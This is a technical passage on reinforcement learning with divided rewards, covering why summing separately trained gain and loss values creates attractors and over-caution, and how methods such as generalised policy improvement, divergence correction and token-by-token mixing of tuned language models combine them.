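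One remedy is to replace the sum with an arbitrator that follows whichever channel has the highest single action value, as *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2016) suggests. In a fruit task, this sends the agent to the nearest fruit. In the room it would be a mistake, because the highest single value is the 10 for grabbing, so the fine would not affect the choice.

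### When attractors cannot occur

Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every channel is "progressive", which means that no action is worse for it than losing one turn:

$$Q_k(s,a)\ge\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s,a')$$

Adding these inequalities over the channels shows that every action is worth at least the summed value of a free turn, which contradicts the definition of an attractor. The condition can hold in scheduling. Suppose a machine has two jobs, each one turn from completion, with rewards of 10 and 6. Working on either job only delays the other by a turn. The summed values are 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4 for the larger job, 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 for the smaller one, and 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 for doing nothing, so the machine starts the larger job. The rewards are the same as in the two-goal example, but here the agent can collect both.

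Most navigation tasks fail the condition, because a step away from a goal is worse than standing still. A loss channel can satisfy it only if there are no losses. If the best loss value in some state is −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, every action would need a value of at least 0.9 × −10 = −9, but even the best action falls short. If the best loss value is 0, every other action would also need a value of 0, so no action could lead to an expected loss.

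Another theorem covers tasks in which moves can be undone. It rules out attractors if every action has an action that reverses it, no reward is negative, and

$$\gamma\le\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. To see why, group the channels by their favourite action and add up the best values in each group. Let $L$ be the largest group's total and $R$ the total for all the other channels. If the agent takes the largest group's favourite action, that group gets its full value. The others can at worst undo the move on the next turn, which sets them back two turns, so they get at least $\gamma^2R$. A free turn would be worth $\gamma(L+R)$, and $L+\gamma^2R$ is at least that much if $L\ge\gamma R$. There are at most $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ other groups, none larger than $L$, so the limit on the discount factor guarantees this.

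The proof requires rewards of zero or more because an agent can reverse a move without undoing the harm it caused. An agent that steps into a fire can step out again, but it still gets burned. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent whose loss channel can receive negative rewards.

Even for gains alone, the limit on the discount factor is strict. With four directions of movement it is 1/3, which shrinks a reward of 1 to about 0.00002 after ten steps. The practical limit in a maze is somewhat higher. Four equal fruits around the player create an attractor when the discount factor is above 1/3, but the player can stand still only by pushing against a wall. The wall leaves room for only three fruits, which raises the threshold to the 0.5 in the earlier example.

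Some tasks without losses also fall outside the theorem because moves are hard to undo. Laroche and colleagues describe a car on a hilltop with equal goals on either side. The car drives down faster than it can climb back, so heading for one goal delays reaching the other by more than two turns. An agent that sums greedy values would stay at the top.

A greedy agent can still behave suboptimally in a task without attractors. The theorems guarantee only that the agent would not prefer a free turn to all of its other actions, not that it picks the best of those actions. Conversely, when there are losses, a state can meet the definition of an attractor without any error in the values, so the definition alone doesn't show that staying is a mistake. For example, if every available action leads to a loss of at least 5, an undivided agent would also choose a free turn, because postponing a loss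 of 5 reduces it to 4.5.

### Staying near danger

An agent stuck between fruits misses rewards but doesn't get hurt. Losses make the problem more serious because the loss channel values a step near danger as if the agent will move away next, while the gain channel values the same step as if the agent will go on to the prize. The sum includes the prize but only one step of danger, so the agent in the room waits at any discount factor above 0.1.

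The loss of 1 per step could stand for a 10% chance of a wound with a loss of 10, which has the same average and leaves all the values unchanged. The chance of at least one wound is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, after ten steps, and about 90% after 22. Each time the agent chooses, the loss channel includes only the next step's risk. But the agent makes the same choice again on the following step, so the true expected loss from waiting is 10 times what the channel includes.

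The agent still chooses to wait if a wound is fatal and ends the task. Waiting then has a gain value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, because the agent survives to take the prize nine times in ten. The loss value is still −1, so the sum is 7.1, compared with 0 for leaving. The agent therefore keeps waiting until it is wounded, which is certain to happen eventually.

Raising the fine for grabbing the prize wouldn't stop the agent from waiting near it. Even with a fine of 1,000, the summed value of waiting would stay at 8, because the gain channel never receives the fine and the loss channel's best plan avoids it. Lowering the fine to 5 would make grabbing the best action, with a net gain of 5, but the agent would still wait and get −10. It would stop waiting only if the fine fell below 2, in which case it would grab the prize, or if the penalty for waiting rose above 9 per step, in which case it would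 leave.

Let $c$ be the cost of delaying by one step, and $B$ the best summed value among the other actions. If delaying leaves the agent in the same state, the agent delays when

$$\gamma\big[V^{*}_{+}(s)+V^{*}_{-}(s)\big]-c>B$$

Harm of this kind requires four things. The channels must favour different next actions, the agent must be able to delay, the delay must cost something, and the discount factor must be high enough for the inequality to hold. Changing the room to remove each condition in turn gives the following results for an agent that starts there:

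| Change to the room | Sum for waiting | What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Waits forever | −10 |
| The prize carries no fine | 8 | Grabs, for a sum of 10 | 10 |
| The agent can't wait | – | Leaves | 0 |
| Waiting costs nothing | 9 | Waits forever | 0 |
| The discount factor is 0.05 | −0.5 | Leaves | 0 |

When waiting carries no penalty, the agent gets stuck but is not harmed. Removing the waiting action gets it moving only if it has no other way to delay. In the Pac-Boy examples, it can delay just as well by pushing against a wall or moving back and forth between similar squares.

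*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds up separate value functions to control robot motion. It also links the error from summing to planning more than one step ahead, and notes that the error is smaller when the same actions are good under several of those functions.

### The Pac-Boy experiments

Laroche and colleagues tested all three kinds of channel in Pac-Boy. The maze is an 11-by-11 grid with walls. Each possible fruit location starts with a fruit half the time, so a game begins with 37.5 fruits on average. Two ghosts move at random, and the game ends when the player eats the last fruit or after 300 steps. Each fruit location has its own channel, which switches off when the fruit is gone. Each ghost has a channel that receives the positions of the player and that ghost.

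The agents trained for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps and played 80 test games after each round. The highest possible average score is 37.5, and a player that moves at random scores about −80. Laroche and colleagues also trained two undivided agents. One used Q-learning with a linear formula over the same 17,252 features as the channels, and the other used DQN with "clipped" rewards, meaning that the size of each reward was limited.

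| Agent | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy channels | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Greedy channels | 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning |
| Joint-policy channels | 0.9 | Near-optimal |
| Random-policy channels | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely ate every fruit |
| DQN, clipped rewards | – | Far from optimal, and sometimes touched ghosts |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the greedy agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stopped. It moved only when a ghost came too close, then dodged it perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same design gave the best results and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner than the joint-policy agent. A discount factor of 0.4 is above the theorem's limit of 1/3 but below the practical limit of 1/2. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Pac-Boy, because touching a ghost brings a loss, but its prediction for the fruit channels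 fits the results.

The greedy agent at 0.9 missed most of its fruit but didn't get hurt. A greedy ghost channel is accurate if the agent dodges at the last moment, as it does in Pac-Boy, where the values change as a ghost approaches and the agent moves. In the room, every step of waiting is equally dangerous, so the values never change and nothing prompts the agent to leave. The Pac-Boy results therefore show that attractors occur in practice, but not whether an agent will keep exposing itself to a steady danger.

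In their earlier version, Laroche and colleagues report a compromise that uses both kinds of channel. They gave the ghosts greedy channels and the fruits joint-policy channels, and the agent did very well even with a high discount factor. Their explanation is that ghost channels only push the agent away, so they can't create the competing goals that leave it stuck.

This combination also gets the agent out of the room. The gain channel learns that the arbitrator won't take the prize, so waiting has a gain value of 0 and a loss value of −1, and the agent leaves. But the combination isn't safe in every task. Suppose each step of waiting also brought a gain of 0.5. If the arbitrator were waiting while the channels learned, the gain value of waiting would rise to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, because it would include the gains from every future step of waiting. The greedy loss value would stay at −1, because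 it would include only one step of danger. The sum of 4 would keep the agent in the room, for a true return of −5.

### The price of a low discount factor

A low discount factor works in Pac-Boy because fruits are plentiful, so the agent rarely needs to look far ahead, and always going for the nearest fruit is close to the best policy. To test this under harder conditions, Laroche and colleagues added random noise, averaging zero, to each channel's reward on every turn. The correct values stayed the same, but the channels had to learn them from noisier samples.

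Joint-policy channels with a discount factor of 0.9 now did better than greedy channels with 0.4, even when their noise had a standard deviation ten times as large (0.1 versus 0.01). After ten steps of discounting, a fruit worth 1 has a value of 0.35 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.0001 at 0.4, so in the greedy channels only nearby fruits had values that could be distinguished from noise. Raising the greedy channels' discount factor would have brought back the attractors. Laroche and colleagues expect the same weakness when moves have random outcomes or when the channels use approximate versions of the state.

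The researchers found a similar trade-off in a smaller experiment, in which neural networks learned to predict values for a 5 by 5 grid with five fruits. They calculated the correct values directly and trained each network on 1,000 examples. One network learned the number of steps needed to collect all the fruit, another learned the best total return, and others learned the greedy values, either summed or separately for each fruit. With perfect values, the greedy target gave much worse behaviour than the other two, but it was the easiest to learn from so few examples, especially when the network learned a separate value for each fruit. This advantage disappeared as the discount factor approached 1, where attractors caused performance to fall sharply.

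### Refusing to cross a safe bridge

Random-policy channels don't create attractors, because they all evaluate the same behaviour, but they make the agent too cautious near danger. In Pac-Boy, the random-policy agent often failed to eat the last few fruits because the ghost values outweighed the fruit values, even when the ghosts were far away. The same problem occurred in Ms. Pac-Man, so van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the gain values.

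Laroche and colleagues note that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge. Suppose a bridge is three squares long, with a reward of 10 at the far end and a discount factor of 0.9. On each square, the agent can walk forward or step off either side, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the task. An agent that always walks forward crosses safely, so stepping onto the bridge is worth $0.9^3\times10=7.29$. A random walker steps off two times out of three on every square. Its expected return is (10 − 10 − 10)/3 = −3.33 from the last square, −7.67 from the middle square and −8.97 from the first. The agent therefore values stepping onto the bridge at 0.9 × (−8.97) = −8.07 and stays away.

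The agent would not cross until the prize reached about 309, although the penalty for a fall is still only 10. If the bridge were one square longer, the prize would have to reach about 1,050. Splitting the reward does not cause this error, since an undivided agent that evaluated random behaviour would make it too.

Greedy channels give the right answer on the bridge because walking forward is best for both the gain channel and the loss channel, so their values of 7.29 and 0 add up correctly. Joint-policy channels with access to the full state would also cross. In Pac-Boy, though, Laroche and colleagues found that joint-policy ghost channels made the agent somewhat more cautious than greedy ones did. Each ghost channel received too little of the state to predict the arbitrator's next move, so its values included moves towards the ghost that the arbitrator would never have made. A discount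 factor close to 0.4 slightly improved the joint-policy agent, partly because it reduced the influence of distant ghosts.

### Local minima in robot potential fields

Roboticists had a similar problem decades earlier with potential field methods, in which a robot steers by adding imaginary forces. The target pulls the robot, each obstacle pushes it away, and the robot moves in the direction of the total force. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) describe problems with one such method that they had developed. The target's pull had a constant strength, and each obstacle's push weakened with the square of its distance from the robot.

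The best-known problem is that the forces can cancel out before the robot reaches the target. Suppose the target lies directly behind the obstacle, the pull has a strength of 1, and the push has a strength of $4/d^2$ at $d$ metres from the obstacle. The forces balance at 2 metres. If the robot moves closer, the push drives it back, and if it moves away, the pull brings it forward. Roboticists call such a point a local minimum. A robot can get trapped in one inside a U-shaped obstacle, and small random movements won't free it, much as random tie-breaking doesn't free an agent from an attractor. Koren and Borenstein addressed this by watching for traps and having a separate planner find a new path from the available information.

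Doorways cause a problem similar to the one at the bridge. As a robot approaches a doorway, the pushes from the two sides of the frame combine into a force pointing straight back from the opening. If the pull toward the goal is too weak to overcome this force, the robot may turn away from a gap it could pass through without touching either side.

Koren and Borenstein also found that their robot, which weighed about 125 kg, could swing from side to side. They tested it at 0.8 metres per second with obstacles entered into its map by hand, so that sensor errors couldn't affect the results. In a wide corridor, it adjusted smoothly when one wall jutted out. In a narrow corridor, the same change made it swing more and more widely until it collided. The risk is greater when the robot moves faster, steers more slowly or updates less often. They eventually replaced potential fields with a different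 method. These swings are a different problem from attractors, because the player surrounded by eight fruits would move back and forth however quickly and accurately it moved.

The local minima also differ from attractors in their cause. The robot gets trapped because it is pulled towards the target without a planned route around walls. Roboticists can avoid this by calculating the forces from a map of the whole area, so that the target is the only resting point. A greedy gain channel's values are already based on a planned route, so an agent that followed them alone would find its way out of a U-shaped obstacle. The agent gets stuck because the gain and loss values are based on different routes, and improving either plan wouldn't help. The two methods also tend to misjudge danger in opposite directions. Potential fields include obstacles that the robot would pass safely, so it may stop short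 of a hazard, whereas greedy loss values exclude dangers that the agent will go on facing, so it may stop inside one.

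## Combining gain and loss channels after they have been trained

Joint-policy channels have to learn alongside the arbitrator, and that isn't always possible. Two teams may have trained the channels separately, or a designer may want to combine them with many different weights without retraining each time. Adding the values of greedy channels after training leaves the agent waiting in the room forever. Other methods do better but require extra information. The most reliable one needs a complete model of the environment, while the least demanding needs only each trained policy's action probabilities.

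### Narrowing the bounds with a model

The merging algorithm of Singh and Cohn requires a model of where every action leads and what reward it gives. The algorithm uses the trained channels' values to set a lower and an upper bound on the total value of each state. It then calculates a range of values for each action from the bounds on the next states, and discards any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. A discarded action can't be optimal, so the algorithm never reconsiders it. It repeats these steps until one action remains in each state, or until the remaining ranges are too narrow to matter.

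In the room with the reaching action, which has a total of 5, the loss channel's best value gives a lower bound of 0 and the sum of the two best values gives an upper bound of 10. The ranges then change as follows:

| Round | Grab | Reach | Leave | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 5 | 0 | −1 to 8 |
| 2 | Discarded | 5 | Discarded | 3.5 to 6.2 |
| 3 | Discarded | 5 | Discarded | 3.5 to 4.58 |

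After the third round, waiting is worth less than 5 at best, so only reaching remains. In the hall, the algorithm can discard exiting after the first round, because entering is already worth at least 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The upper bound for waiting starts at the same 8 that misled the greedy agent. It falls because the algorithm takes one maximum over the combined values in each round, instead of a separate maximum for each channel. If the agent has to act early, Singh and Cohn's method is to take the action with the highest lower bound. From the first round on, that action is reaching.

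The test of the algorithm used a 5 by 5 grid with a predator and a piece of food. The predator always moves towards the agent at half the agent's speed. The agent earns 1 for each piece of food, which then reappears somewhere else, and 0.5 for each step on which it avoids the predator. The agent moves at random one time in ten. Finding food and avoiding the predator are separate tasks with 625 states each, and each takes about 1,000 updates to solve, while the combined task has 15,625 states and takes nearly a million updates.

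An agent that looked one step ahead and summed the two tasks' values needed no further updates, but it earned much less than the best policy. The merging algorithm started from the same finished solutions and reached the optimum four to five times faster than learning the combined task from scratch. It still needed 200,000 updates or more because it had to work through the combined states, which dividing the reward was meant to avoid.

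The reward of 0.5 for each safe step recodes a danger as a gain. This is harmless if the game continues after the predator catches the agent, because the reward ranks policies the same way as a penalty of 0.5 for each unsafe step. The two are not equivalent in the room, where the agent can choose when the task ends.

### Choosing between finished policies

An agent without a model can still ask how well each finished policy would do on the total reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call their method generalised policy improvement. Let $\pi_i$ be the finished policy of channel $i$, and let $Q^{\pi_i}$ be its action values for gains and losses together. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies:

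$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\max_{i}Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If the estimated values are exact, the resulting policy is never worse than any of the policies it draws on. Suppose the agent makes one choice by this rule and then follows whichever old policy is better from there. It does at least as well as it would by following either old policy from the start, because the old policies' own actions were among the options. Making a second choice by the rule before switching to an old policy can't lower the value, because the same argument applies in the next state. The same is true of every further choice, and therefore of an agent that always follows the rule. If the estimated values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy can be worse than the best old policy by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\varepsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9.

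Evaluating every old policy again for each new reward would be expensive. Barreto and colleagues avoid this with successor features, which are running predictions of how much of each ingredient of the reward a policy will collect. With gains and losses as the ingredients, they are simply the gain value and the loss value of one fixed policy. For any weights $w_{+}$ and $w_{-}$, the total is

$$Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)=w_{+}\,Q^{\pi_i}_{+}(s,a)+w_{-}\,Q^{\pi_i}_{-}(s,a)$$

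Gain and loss values can be added when both are for the same fixed policy. The gain channel therefore has to record the losses its policy would incur as well as the gains, which an ordinary greedy channel never does. Once each channel records both, the agent can try new weights by multiplying each policy's gain and loss values by them and adding the results.

In the room with the reaching action, the finished gain policy grabs and the finished loss policy leaves. The following table compares their values on the total reward with the best possible values and with the summed greedy values:

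| Action | Gain policy afterwards | Loss policy afterwards | Higher of the two | True best value | Summed greedy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit the hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter the room | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Grab | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Reach | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | −2.8 | −1 | −1 | 3.5 | 8 |

An agent that starts in the room reaches and gets 5, although neither finished policy would reach. In the hall, the same agent exits for 1 and misses a plan worth 4.5, because entering is valuable only if the agent reaches on the next step, and the values for entering assume that it will grab or leave. The method evaluates every first action but assumes that the agent follows one of the old policies afterward.

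Sometimes one step is enough. If the designer halves the weight on losses, entering and then grabbing is worth 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 3.6, so the agent enters. Once inside, it reaches instead of grabbing, and its actual return is 0.9 × (6 − 0.5) = 4.95, the best possible.

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, but their limit is proportional to the distance between the new weights and weights the agent has already trained on. In the room, the gain channel trained with a weight of 0 on losses and the loss channel with a weight of 0 on gains, so neither is close to the real task. The limit allows a shortfall of up to about 312, while the actual shortfall in the hall is 3.5.

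A better remedy is to store another policy, trained with full weight on gains and any weight between about 0.36 and 6 on losses. That policy would reach, and evaluating it on the total reward would give the correct value of entering, 4.5. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) addresses which policies to store. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the stored features can reproduce.

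Barreto and colleagues tested the method in four connected rooms containing good and bad objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps across 250 tasks. Their agent collected more than twice as much reward as an earlier method for reusing policies, which collected about twice as much as Q-learning. The agents kept learning on each new task, so these figures don't measure the effect of combining finished policies alone. In a second test, a simulated arm practised reaching for four targets and also improved on eight others for which it had no specialised policy.

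### Adding the values of randomised policies

A third approach still adds the channels' values, but trains each channel with a soft policy, which picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are, and training adds a reward for keeping the actions varied. If the gain policy allows many routes to the prize and the loss policy allows many routes around the danger, some routes are likely to suit both.

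Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, average the soft action values of two finished policies. They average the rewards too, so the difference from a sum is only one of scale. If $\bar{Q}$ is the average and $Q^{*}$ the correct soft value for the averaged reward, then

$$\bar{Q}(s,a)-C(s,a)\le Q^{*}(s,a)\le\bar{Q}(s,a)$$

The upper bound is the familiar overestimate. The gap $C$ is the most reward an agent could collect from the next state on if its only reward were the disagreement between the two policies. Haarnoja and colleagues measure this disagreement with a Rényi divergence, $-2\ln\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_{+}(a)\,\pi_{-}(a)}$. With two actions, if one policy picks them 60% and 40% of the time and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.04. At 90% and 10% it is 1.02, and if one policy always picks the first action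 and the other always picks the second, it is infinite. They conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to being combined this way.

Randomness alone doesn't remove a real conflict. Training both channels at a temperature of 1 in the original room, without reaching, gives waiting a soft gain value of 9.39 and a soft loss value of −0.61. The combined policy then waits about 98% of the time, averaging 60 steps before it does anything else.

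The method worked well on a real robot arm. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle, then ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The stacking policy hit the obstacle in every run but still stacked the blocks in 30% of them, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in every run. But the avoidance policy had also been rewarded for moving towards the target block, so the two policies already matched along much of the route, which makes this case more like the safe bridge than the room.

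Haarnoja and colleagues ended by asking whether a correction could remove the bias, and Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derived one. For equal weights, they subtract a term $C$, now exact instead of a bound, which satisfies

$$C(s,a)=-\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sum_{a'}\sqrt{\pi_{+}(a'\mid s')\,\pi_{-}(a'\mid s')}\;e^{-C(s',a')/\alpha}\Big]$$

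If the two policies match in every later state, the square roots add up to 1 and the correction is 0. The less the policies overlap, the more the formula subtracts. The term inside the exponential carries disagreements from further in the future back to the present, as bootstrapping does for rewards.

Hunt and colleagues call summing "optimistic" and generalised policy improvement "pessimistic", which fits the values for entering the room: 9 from summing, 0 from policy improvement and 4.5 in truth. They compared the methods on an 8 by 8 grid:

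| Pair of goals | Summed values | Policy improvement | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Poor | Good | Good |
| Left and up | Good | Inconsistent | Good |
| Separate rewards in one corner, shared rewards in another | Poor | Poor | Good |

With goals on the left and right, the best plan is to commit to one side. An existing policy already does this, but an agent that follows the summed values doesn't. With goals on the left and at the top, the agent can pursue both, but policy improvement doesn't consistently do so. In the third task, each policy leads to its own reward of 1, while the best plan is to go to the opposite corner, where both channels receive 0.75. Reaching is similar because it has the highest total without being the best option for either channel.

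The correction also led to better behaviour than summing on a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant", although policy improvement did well on the ant too. The agent can learn the correction from the experience it collected while training the channels, and the experience from each channel need not include the other's rewards. However, this takes a further round of learning, and an agent that uses arbitrary weights must learn a correction for every weighting. The difficulty grows considerably with more than two policies. An agent that only adds one gain channel to one loss channel is the easiest case, because it needs a single correction at equal weights.

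### Reaching either goal

In one class of problems, finished policies combine exactly with no correction at all. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considers an agent that starts from some passive random behaviour and pays a cost for departing from it. The component problems share the same dynamics and running costs and differ only in the final cost $f_k$, which depends on where the agent ends up. Let $v_k(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $x$ in problem $k$. Todorov works with the "desirability" $z_k(x)=e^{-v_k(x)}$, which turns the Bellman equation into a linear one. Solutions of a linear equation can be added, so if the new final cost is

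$$f(x)=-\ln\sum_k w_k\,e^{-f_k(x)}$$

then $\sum_k w_k z_k(x)$ is exactly the new desirability. The agent follows a mixture of the old policies and gives more weight to whichever is doing better in the current state.

But this final cost is low when either goal is reached. Suppose each of two components has a final cost of 0 at its own target and 5 everywhere else. With equal weights, the combined cost is about 0.69 at either target and 5 elsewhere, so reaching one target is enough. In Todorov's simulation of arm movements, the combined controller takes the hand to one of two targets and can switch to the other if something pushes the hand off course.

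Collecting both rewards is a different problem from doing well on either one. If the agent in the room only had to do well on gains or on losses, it could take the prize, and the size of the fine would hardly matter. Haarnoja and colleagues similarly distinguish either moving to a target or avoiding an obstacle from doing both. Todorov's result also requires all components to share their running costs, which excludes a loss that builds up along the way in only one channel, like the penalty for waiting. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) adds that the agent's controls must push the system only in directions in which random noise also pushes it.

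### Mixing language models word by word

Developers often tune a language model to earn a reward while penalising it for moving too far from a reference model. Ideally, the tuned model $\pi_k$ gives a whole answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_k(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two models have been tuned separately on $r_1$ and $r_2$, the ideal model for the average of the two rewards follows directly:

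$$\pi(y)\propto\sqrt{\pi_1(y)\,\pi_2(y)}$$

This is exact because choosing a whole answer counts as a single action, with no later choices on which the channels could differ. But turning these products into probabilities would require summing them over every possible answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, therefore apply the rule one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the whole-answer version a "global" product of experts and the token-by-token version a "local" one.

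The local version brings back the greedy channels' mistake. Each model's probability for the next word reflects how that model would continue the answer, when in fact the mixture will continue it. Suppose one model is tuned for fast travel and the other for safe travel, and they give these probabilities to three pieces of advice:

| Answer | Speed model | Safety model | Mixed over whole answers | Mixed word by word |
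|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 69% | 1% | 18% | 35% |
| Drive slowly | 1% | 69% | 18% | 35% |
| Take a train | 30% | 30% | 64% | 30% |

Both models start with "drive" 70% of the time, so the word-by-word mixture does too. It must then continue with one of two endings, and each model gives a different one almost no probability. Mixing over whole answers favours the train, which has a reasonable probability under both models.

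Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured this gap using GPT-2, a small, old model. They combined its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions both as whole strings and word by word. As a check, they also scored the completions with a single prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The whole-string scores correlated at 0.958 with this check, and the word-by-word scores at only 0.090. Mixing word by word put too much probability on "a great guy", which starts with words that are likely under both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan".

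Chan and colleagues correct the word-by-word rule with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several answers in parallel. It weights each partial answer to correct for how much the rule has over- or underrated it, then replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. With enough partial answers, the results approach the whole-string mixture. On tasks such as writing database queries and solving maths problems, closer approximations of the product mostly came with higher accuracy. The experiments combined different prompts and different models, but not models tuned on separate rewards.

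The correction doesn't always matter. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a similar correction for combining a model's answers across several lines of reasoning, but it mostly changed the wording rather than the model's performance on the task. This is probably because the same model was attempting the same question in every line of reasoning, so there was little conflict to correct.

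The most direct test for separate rewards compares the mixture with a model trained on the combined reward. Shi and colleagues found that, with equal weight on each objective, mixing three tuned models gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. Mixing fell short of retraining when the aim was to balance harmlessness and humour. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, mostly with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Across four sets of tuned models, the median error of the mixtures was between 0.05 and 0.28, measured as a share of the reward that retraining would have gained. When they repeated the retraining on two of the sets with a different random seed, the new runs differed from the originals by 0.12 and 0.17.

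In one test, Hamidieh and colleagues rewarded models for solving maths problems correctly and for the length of their answers. The mixture came within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length, while the best single model could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. These results suggest that word-by-word mixing often performs nearly as well as retraining. But the researchers had to strengthen the mixture on two of the four sets. On one of these, whose models had learned from fixed examples instead of their own answers, the mixture usually matched the retrained model's reward but not its behaviour. In 19 of 32 cases there, the retrained model's word choices were no closer to the mixture's than to those of the untuned reference model.

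No shortcut can be reliable for every reward. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) shows that when an algorithm must commit to one token at a time and the reward can be any function of the whole answer, the difficulty grows exponentially with the answer's length. Methods that work well must therefore rely on some regularity in the rewards or the models.

Other systems avoid adding values from incompatible futures. *Collab* (2025) estimates how well each of several finished models would complete the answer according to the target reward, then picks the token with the highest estimate. This is close to generalised policy improvement and, like it, can miss an opening that leads to a high reward only if the rest of the answer is unlike anything the finished models would write. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the value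 of every reward assuming that one shared reference model will finish the answer. These values can therefore be added correctly, but like the values of random-policy channels, they can be too low for a good opening that the reference model would usually continue badly.

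## What the arbitrator can do about scale, weights and vetoes

Adding gain and loss values can go wrong for two unrelated reasons. The channels may evaluate a policy that the agent won't follow, or they may measure reward in different units. The first problem occurs in the room, where gains and losses share a unit but the agent that sums greedy values still waits forever, and no weight corrects this. The second occurs if the designer of an agent with joint-policy channels accidentally multiplies every loss by 10. The agent then learns the best policy for the wrong total. It turns down the smaller prize, which has a gain of 6 and a loss of 1, because it calculates 6 − 10 = −4 instead of 6 − 1 = 5. An arbitrator can correct this completely by dividing the loss values by 10 throughout learning.

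### Changing the weight on losses

If the arbitrator in the original room multiplies the greedy loss values by a weight $w$ before adding them to the gain values, it assigns $10-12w$ to grabbing, 0 to leaving and $9-w$ to waiting. The last column of the table gives the actual return of an agent that starts in the hall, with gains and losses counted at their true size.

| Weight on losses | Grab | Leave | Wait | Choice in the room | Return from the hall |
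|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.4 | 0 | 8.95 | Grab | −1.8 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 8 | Wait | −9 |
| 5 | −50 | 0 | 4 | Wait | −9 |
| 10 | −110 | 0 | −1 | Leave | 0 |

The agent waits at any weight between 1/11 and 9. It grabs at lower weights and leaves at higher ones, and leaving is the right choice in the room. But no weight makes it exit from the hall for 1. Entering has a greedy loss value of 0, so it looks worth 9 at any weight. If the room also offers the smaller prize, no weight makes the agent take it either. Taking that prize and waiting both have a greedy loss value of −1, so a higher weight lowers them equally and waiting stays 3 ahead.

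A weight above 9 also makes some previously correct choices wrong. The delivery robot's main road was the best option, with a gain value of 4 and a loss value of −1. At a weight of 10 its sum is −6, and the robot stays at the depot. A weight just above 9 also isn't enough in every case. If the prize in the room were 100, the agent would keep waiting unless the weight were above 90.

### Arrow's theorem applied to an arbitrator

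When units don't match, someone has to decide how they compare. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that an arbitrator without this information can't be ideal, as Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, recount. The argument concerns modules, meaning channels whose rewards different programmers may have written separately. It treats the agent as a society of modules and the choice of an action as a vote, then applies a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. An ideal arbitrator would meet five conditions:

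| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universality | The arbitrator can handle any set of modules, whatever their preferences |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the arbitrator picks it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The arbitrator's preference between two actions doesn't depend on any third action |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying all of one module's values by a positive number doesn't change the choice |
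| Non-dictatorship | No module gets its way every time |

With three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. Arrow's original list was slightly different. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), unanimity replaced two of its conditions only in the second edition of his book.

A plain sum of values meets every condition except scale invariance. An arbitrator can restore scale invariance by using only the modules' rankings, but then irrelevant alternatives can affect its choice. Suppose that, in each channel, it gives an action one point for every other action it beats. If the agent in the room can only grab or leave, the two actions tie at one point each. Now add a third action, smashing the display case, with a gain of 5 and a loss of −20. The scores become three for grabbing, two for leaving and one for smashing, so the agent grabs because of an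 added action that it should never take.

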